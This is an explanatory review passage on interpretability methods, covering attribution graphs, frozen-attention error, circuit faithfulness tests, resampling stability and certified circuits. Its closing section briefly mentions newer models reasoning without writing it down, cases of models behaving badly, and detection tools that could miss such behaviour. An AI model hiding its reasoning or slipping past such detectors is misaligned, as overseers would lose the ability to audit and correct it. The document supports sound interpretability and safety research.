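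Pruning needs a measure of each node's influence along all paths. The method takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of any length is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Influence is calculated from the absolute values of the inputs, so a feature with inputs of 5 and −4 passes 5/9 and 4/9 of its influence back to them, even though they nearly cancel. A node can therefore have a lot of influence in the graph but little net effect.

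In one example, the 18-layer model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for outputting its first letter in the right position, and from there to features for outputting "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show.

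### Testing the graph against the model

To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues group features with similar roles by hand, change a whole group in the original model and check whether other groups respond as the graph predicts. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has one path for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the final digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, from 6 + 6, so they advise against reading too much into the exact digits.

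These tests keep the attention weights at their original values, so they can't reveal any error that comes from freezing attention. A direct edge is also almost certain to pass, because the test applies nearly the same fixed weights that produced the edge. The tests can check indirect effects, such as whether suppressing "Digital" also weakens "DAG" through the features in between. But even when testing these effects, the researchers usually chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the output.

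Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph and compared the size of the change in each later feature with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is high enough to choose what to test next. They also made the same change in the frozen replacement and the original model, with attention fixed in both. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers. Long chains in a graph are therefore less reliable than short ones, even though the attributions in both add up exactly.

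Cross-layer features make the chains shorter. On one analogy about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. But a single feature that writes to many layers can hide steps that the original model takes. On a prompt that leads from Copenhagen to Denmark, the per-layer transcoders showed features for the city and the country reinforcing each other over several layers, an interaction that the cross-layer graph left out.

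### Error terms and plain neurons

Error terms also leave a gap, because they feed into the graph but their own origins are unexplained. In a graph for a patent-office sentence ending in "telephone", about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest began in error terms. For a malware request written with scrambled capitals and letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph couldn't show why Haiku refused.

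The model's own neurons have no reconstruction error and need no training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on one H100 for a 2-billion-parameter model and about 3,800 hours for a 9-billion-parameter model. But when they kept only the neurons above an activation threshold, the neurons did substantially worse than either kind of transcoder on reconstruction and interpretability.

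*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits built from MLP neurons performed as well as equally sparse circuits of SAE features. The neuron circuits also reproduced earlier findings made with cross-layer transcoders. This is possible even if most neurons are hard to interpret, because a small set can account for a particular behaviour while most neurons matter for something else.

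This weakens the case for training a replacement before tracing a circuit, but it doesn't make the attribution exact. A neuron's activation function is still nonlinear, so a method has to approximate it or freeze it at an observed ratio, as RelP does. With a transcoder, the gap between the linear model and the real one appears as an error term, whereas with neurons it is included in the edges, where it is harder to see.

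### Why attention went where it did

The main limitation of attribution graphs is that they don't explain why attention heads attend where they do. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, so the model said "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt. But the graph doesn't show why the model copied that word and not another. A head attended to "Sally" because it came after an earlier "Aunt", and the graph omits this step because the attention weights are frozen.

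Suppose a token's value is 10, and the word "Aunt" raises the head's weight on that token from 0.1 to 0.9, so the head's output from that token rises from 1 to 9. With the weight frozen at 0.9, the token's value gets all 9 units of credit and "Aunt" gets none, although the output would have been 1 without "Aunt". Saturated attention can also happen to give a component a score near zero, but freezing the weights always gives zero credit for changing them.

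Ameisen and colleagues say that for many prompts this makes the graphs essentially useless. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced Haiku's answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap four months later. Queries and keys are both linear in the residual stream, so if we write the stream at each position as a sum of SAE features, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs:

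score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ)

Here aᵢ and fᵢ are the activations and directions of features at the query position, bⱼ and gⱼ are those at the key position, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. If we also include terms for constants and for the part of each stream that the features miss, and treat normalisation as linear, the terms add up exactly to the score.

Assigning credit to pairs of features avoids the double counting that comes from scoring each factor of a product separately, but there are many more pairs than features. If 100 features are active at each position, one head's score for one pair of tokens has 10,000 terms.

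For "Aunt Sally", the heads that copied the name attended to it mainly because it was a name and, more specifically, the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in their effect on the attention scores of the chosen heads. Haiku then stopped copying the name and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this result, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads. They suspect that later heads compensate for the change when their attention isn't frozen.

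On the multiple-choice question, the important heads attended to features that mark a correct answer, to some extent in any context but more strongly when the context required choosing an option. In another case, Haiku gave "grand" as the French opposite of "petit". The heads that carried the change from small to large responded to "opposite" features at the query position, and suppressing those features led the model to predict synonyms of "petit".

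The method explains an attention score, but the head uses an attention weight, which also depends on the scores of the other positions. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every position, but they have no automatic way to find the terms that mattered by keeping another position's score low.

Adding attention also made the attribution less exact in the MLP layers. Between two features several layers apart, information can pass through many sequences of heads. With 16 heads in each layer and five layers in between, choosing one head or none at each layer gives 17⁵, or about 1.4 million sequences. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues used SAE features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and they could calculate each head's share of it. But these features don't replace the MLP layers as transcoders do, so the edges through MLP layers are ordinary gradient estimates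 again. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* approaches the same question differently, by splitting the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts. A token gets a high score when its key and the query align within one of these parts.

### How much of an effect passes through attention weights?

The error from freezing attention depends on how much of a component's effect comes from changing the attention weights. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this in six language models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters: GPT-2 Small, three Pythia models, SmolLM2-360M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. The 78 tasks covered grammar, sentiment, facts about the world and IOI. They replaced the whole residual-stream vector at one position and layer with its value on a second input, then repeated the patch with all later attention weights held at their unpatched values.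 With attention frozen, the patches kept 90% of their effect, summed over 18,221 locations.

This result is encouraging for methods that freeze attention, but it isn't a general measure of their accuracy. The MLP layers and normalisation could still respond, and a sum can hide locations where only attention mattered. Most of the paired inputs also shared a sentence frame and differed in a few words, so heads could often attend to the same positions in both. Multiple-choice questions where the correct option moves from B to C might give a very different number.

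Interventions that learn what to patch depended much more on attention. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a single direction in the residual stream so that patching only the component along it makes the output follow the second input. At 16,489 of the locations, patching along this direction changed the output more than patching the whole vector did. Freezing attention removed 39% of the summed effect of the learned directions, and 58% of the amount by which they exceeded the whole-vector patch. The share removed was much larger for words like "ever", which need a word like "no" earlier in the sentence, than for subject-verb agreement.

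In one case, Qwen2.5-0.5B read a film review and judged whether the film was great or terrible. Patching the whole vector at the verb in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of switching the entire review. Patching along the learned direction had 86% of that effect, but only about 9% once attention was frozen.

Patching one component of a state can have a larger effect than patching the whole state, because the component can move the state in a direction in which the two inputs don't differ. Suppose the second input changes the state by (4, 0), and a head's attention score for this position rises by 4 for each unit of the second coordinate. Patching the whole state leaves the score unchanged. Patching only along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 changes the state by (2, 2), which raises the score by 8. If the score began 4 below that of the only other position, the attention weight on this position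 rises from 0.02 to 0.98. An attribution graph would miss this effect because its attention weights are fixed, and so would a test of the graph that held attention fixed. But the effect isn't part of how the model distinguishes the two inputs, since switching between them doesn't change the second coordinate.

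## How do attribution errors become false claims about mechanisms?

The main claim of a paper about circuits is usually a statement such as "these 20 attention heads pick out the indirect object", rather than a score. To get from scores to such a statement, researchers rank the components, cut the ranking off at some point, connect the components that remain, test the resulting circuit and name its parts. Each step can shrink or enlarge an error in a score.

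For example, Zhang and Wang patched all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small on 50 IOI prompts. Head L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4) had an effect of 0.765, but attribution patching estimated only 0.174, which ranked it 27th instead of 7th.

### Ranking and cutting off

Ranking uses only the order of the scores, so errors that leave the order unchanged don't affect it. Zhang and Wang compared the estimated and true rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It was 0.57 on this task, so about 78% of pairs were in the right order. Many of the other pairs probably involve heads that do very little, so their order hardly matters. The error for L4H11 mattered because it moved an important head down 20 places.

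The cutoff then determines which components are included in the circuit. As in the earlier example with six edges, errors that don't move a component across the cutoff don't change the circuit. But if we keep only the top 20 heads, L4H11's underestimated score excludes it. Because the list has a fixed length, a head that doesn't belong takes its place.

| Heads kept | True top heads found by attribution patching | Found after one curvature correction |
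|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 15 | 14 | 15 |
| 20 | 19 | 20 |
| 26 | 25 | 26 |

Attribution patching misses only L4H11 in the lists of 15, 20 and 26 heads. Finding 19 of the top 20 is a good result for a method that takes so little computation, but if the mechanism depends on all 20, the list leaves out a necessary part.

### Twenty parts at once

Suppose a mechanism has 20 necessary parts and a method finds each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability of finding them all is

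0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

On average, the method misses only one of a circuit's 20 parts, but almost two thirds of the circuits it returns are incomplete. It would have to find each part with probability 0.995 to find all 20 nine times out of ten.

The misses are unlikely to be independent, because a saturated attention head can cause attribution to miss several components that act through it. For the same average number of misses, this clustering would leave more circuits complete, but the incomplete ones would be missing more components.

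Connecting the components can add further errors. A method that scores only components has to add the connections afterwards. If it joins every pair, 20 components in 20 different layers get 190 connections, and the components' scores don't show which of these the model uses. Methods that score the connections (edges) avoid this problem, but they have many more scores to get right.

Missing one part can also cause the removal of others that were scored accurately. Suppose head A passes information to head B, which passes it to head C, which writes the answer. If the method misses B, A no longer has a path to the output, so a procedure that removes disconnected parts will delete A too, even though its score was correct.

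### What a faithfulness test can miss

The next step, a faithfulness test, should catch these errors, and a circuit without a crucial part often fails it. However, *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) says a circuit usually has to reproduce at least 80% of the model's behaviour to pass. A circuit can therefore pass without a component that supplies a tenth of the behaviour.

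The effects of omitted components can also cancel. If three components add 5, 3 and −3 to a logit difference, the total is 5. A circuit that contains only the first component has a faithfulness of 100%, although it leaves out two components with large effects.

A circuit can also pass the test because the model has redundant parts. Suppose both activations equal 1 in the earlier example, M = min(1, h₁ + h₂). A circuit that contains only h₁ reproduces the output perfectly. A researcher might conclude that the model relies on h₁, but removing h₁ from the model changes nothing, because h₂ is enough. To discover this, we have to remove the circuit and keep the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists this as a separate kind of test. According to its summary of the methods in seven earlier studies, each study either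 restores the circuit's activations in a corrupted run or replaces everything outside the circuit.

The result also depends on how researchers replace the activations. An earlier study worked out the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small by hand and reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit by replacing single edges instead of whole components, using values from another prompt instead of averages, and making the replacements at every token position instead of selected ones. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, and others below 0%.

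A circuit's score even depends on whether we average over prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the average. But it recovers 75% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, which average 137.5%. For the IOI circuit, averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average could look good even if the circuit failed on some prompts.

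These choices partly determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge carries information about each token's position to an attention head. If we replace the edge's value with its value on another prompt, nothing changes, because the positions are the same in both. If we replace it with zero, the position information disappears and the model fails. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit only under the second test.

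Three methods for finding circuits appeared to fail in an earlier comparison, which replaced activations with zeros to define the correct circuit but with values from other prompts to search for it. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement for both and had all three methods work with edges, all three found the correct circuit, so the claim that the methods had failed was false.

### Choosing and testing with the same score

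Search methods often look for circuits that preserve the output when activations outside the circuit are replaced, and researchers then report how well the output is preserved under the same replacement. Testing on new prompts shows whether the circuit fits only the original prompts, but not whether it works only with those replacement values.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often the worse of two circuits gets the better faithfulness score. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size found by the same method, using EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a method that learns which edges to keep. They counted a circuit as better if it more often gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts or, for the later-year task, a correct answer. Across four language-model tasks, the circuit with the better faithfulness score was the worse one in 13.2% to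 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

These percentages make the errors look worse than they are, because choosing the wrong circuit lost only 0.9 to 2 percentage points on average. The test used 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so one percentage point is about three answers out of 300. Chance alone could reverse the order of many pairs of circuits this close.

The losses were much larger when Geng and colleagues calculated faithfulness by replacing activations with zeros. They made variants of a known circuit for the later-year task by swapping some of its edges for others. The worse variant had the better faithfulness score in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. But they always measured the answers using values from other prompts instead of zeros. Much of this disagreement is therefore probably the problem that Miller and colleagues had described,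 in which the circuit has a different task under each replacement.

Geng and colleagues argue that the score misranks circuits because the replaced values put the circuit in an unfamiliar setting. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly and restored the model's own values on some of the connections outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, on new prompts as well as the original ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. They tried up to 50 random selections for each pair, so luck may explain some of the corrections. Even so, a few values outside the circuits could change which circuit looked better.

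### Different samples and settings

A circuit also depends on which prompts the researcher used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched every edge in GPT-2 Small on many inputs. An edge's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean, so its importance does vary from input to input. The EAP estimates varied more, with a standard deviation often larger than the mean.

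Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new samples from each dataset, with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each one. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. Across GPT-2 Small and two Llama models with 1 billion parameters, the average overlap was 0.561. Two circuits of 20 edges with this overlap would share about 14. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the average was 0.799, but that average leaves out one of the three tasks, so the two aren't directly comparable.

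Changing the method's settings could have a much larger effect. On the later-year task in one of the Llama models, two versions of EAP-IG combined scores across prompts differently and used different replacement values. One version gave a circuit of 28 edges and the other a circuit of 10, with only three edges in common (an overlap of 0.086). Each circuit disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts, so the test gave no reason to prefer either account of the mechanism.

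The lowest overlap in the same comparison was 0.071, between two IOI circuits that shared a single edge. Both circuits gave a different answer from the model on 69% of prompts, so they were failed explanations, and there is little reason to expect failed explanations to agree. Two other settings for IOI produced the same six edges. The error rate of these edges again depended on the kind of replacement, at 69% with one kind and 82% with another.

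Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Some circuits come close to that standard or exceed it. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used EAP-IG to study how four models choose between living and non-living nouns. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for "storm". Circuits from three different samples of prompts had overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0. They may be this stable because all the prompts had the same sentence structure and Punzo and colleagues kept only those on which the model clearly made the right distinction. The circuits worked unevenly on related tasks, so calling them a general circuit for animacy would be too broad, even though they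 are stable.

### One name for several mechanisms

Rai and colleagues show how a dataset can make a circuit's separate mechanisms look like one. They mixed addition problems with prompts about which object is in which box and searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a single circuit. Each circuit in the table contains 5% of the model's edges.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
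|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and boxes circuits each fail on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who mistook the mixture for a single task would get a high faithfulness score and no sign of the mistake.

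The same thing may happen within an ordinary task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, difficulty or subject matter of four tasks and tested whether the circuit for one version worked on another. Each circuit worked on the other version's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. In one model, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

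Edge overlap wouldn't have predicted most of these results. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked in only one, and 0.45 for the few that worked in neither.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their attribution scores before searching for a circuit in each group. A component that the scores miss therefore can't help separate two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

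Single components can also get the wrong name. Zhang and Wang call L4H11 a duplicate-token head, which detects repeated words, and cite a diagonal stripe in its attention pattern as evidence. But a head that always attends to the previous token also produces a diagonal stripe. To decide between these names, we would need prompts on which the two kinds of head attend to different places. Correcting the head's score from 0.174 to 0.765 wouldn't help, because the score measures how much the head matters, not what it does.

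### Circuits made of SAE features

SAE features seem to make naming easier, since each one ideally stands for a single concept. Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits in 2024 to take advantage of this. The method uses gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the output and keeps the features whose estimates exceed a threshold in absolute value.

Zhang and Wang found that the estimates for single features can be very accurate in GPT-2 Small, but accurate estimates don't guarantee a good circuit. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applied the method to sentences that are ambiguous until a later word resolves them. One circuit in Pythia-70M had a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning its logit difference was more than three times the full model's, while one in a Gemma model had a faithfulness of only 0.07. Lowering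 the threshold brought faithfulness towards 1, but slowly and unevenly.

The cutoff for including features in a circuit can lead to false claims about the mechanism even if every attribution score is exact. Suppose 50 features each add 0.02 to the output and the cutoff is 0.05. The circuit omits all 50, which together add 1 to the output. If the omitted features mostly oppose the answer, the circuit will exaggerate the behaviour.

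Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, report a much weaker link between attribution scores and effects. They trained a probe to read the sentiment of film reviews from SAE features in layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, and scored the features using SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × activation. Then they changed each feature in GPT-2 and measured the effect on the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

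With a nonlinear probe, the rankings from the three methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. The signs of the scores also didn't reliably predict the direction of the effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that their scores are accurate for the language model.

However, most of this gap may not be attribution error, because the scores explain the probe while the interventions measure effects in GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed also used a linear probe, for which all three methods give the same, exact scores. Those scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with the size of the effects in GPT-2. The probe probably relies on features that carry information about sentiment but that GPT-2 uses differently when predicting the next word. A researcher who presented the probe's top features as GPT-2's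 mechanism would be making a false claim, even though the scores were correct for the probe.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to change their sentiment and checked whether the scores identified the features that had changed. Their measure is the probability that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. SHAP reached 0.792 when they added a clause expressing sentiment, but only 0.520 when they deleted a sentiment word. They suggest that a deletion makes small changes to many features. Another possible reason is that the features for a deleted word are inactive in the shortened sentence, and a feature close to its baseline gets a score close to zero.

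### Patching the shortlist

Many researchers would reply that they use attribution only to shortlist components, which they then patch. Patching the shortlist exposes false positives, but in the IOI example it wouldn't reveal L4H11, which isn't among the top 20 heads.

A longer list of 30 heads would include L4H11, and in a model with 144 heads we could patch them all. That isn't practical for millions of neurons, so Zhang and Wang use their reliability score to choose which estimates to correct. L4H11 scored 1.32, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3. The correction raised its estimate to 0.404, which is only about half the true effect but enough to put it on a list of 20. In their test, correcting only the flagged components gave 97% of the improvement from correcting everything, with 28% of the computation.

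We can also patch a random sample of the rejected components. If we patch 60 and find no large effects, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the rejected components have a large effect, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. But if we rejected a million neurons, that could still leave almost 50,000 with large effects, so we would need to patch far more to show that the circuit is complete.

### Certified circuits

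Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to guarantee that a circuit doesn't depend on a few particular examples. Their method works with any procedure for finding circuits:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability p, such as 0.6.
2. Search for a circuit using the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Include a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the circuits, such as 95%. Exclude it if it is absent from more than that share.
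5. Abstain on all other components, which also leaves them out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers up to r additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where r is

log(1.5 − τ) / log p

rounded down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. The reason is that a single changed example is absent from 60% of the samples, and the change can't affect those. A component that appeared in 95% of the circuits must still appear in at least 55%. With larger datasets, Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 changes.

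The theorem states that an included component stays included after such a change, but the calculation shows only that the method won't switch to confidently excluding it. A component that appears in 55% of the new circuits is below the 95% threshold, so the method could abstain on it and drop it from the circuit.

The method does produce smaller circuits. On three tasks in GPT-2 Small, its circuits and EAP-IG's both had perfect accuracy, but its circuits had 38% to 75% fewer edges. The results for image classifiers are harder to interpret. On one set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time, so the circuits weren't reproducing the model's behaviour. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%.

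The guarantee holds even if the attribution scores are wrong. Resampling can expose errors that vary with the data, but it makes a consistent error look like a reliable finding. For example, if attribution patching underestimates L4H11 in almost every sample of prompts, the method will exclude it with high confidence.

### Less ambitious accounts

Two major interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda and Kramár, was turning from ambitious reverse engineering to more practical problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose researchers had developed attribution graphs. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable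 components, but over the previous year it had given priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

The first reasons Lindsey gives for the change are that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and that researchers need to investigate cases where models have behaved badly. Lindsey doesn't present the change as a response to attribution errors, but it does affect how they come to light. An omission from a published circuit can go unnoticed until someone patches the missing part. If a tool for detecting bad behaviour overlooks an important component, however, it may miss cases that investigators later find by other means.
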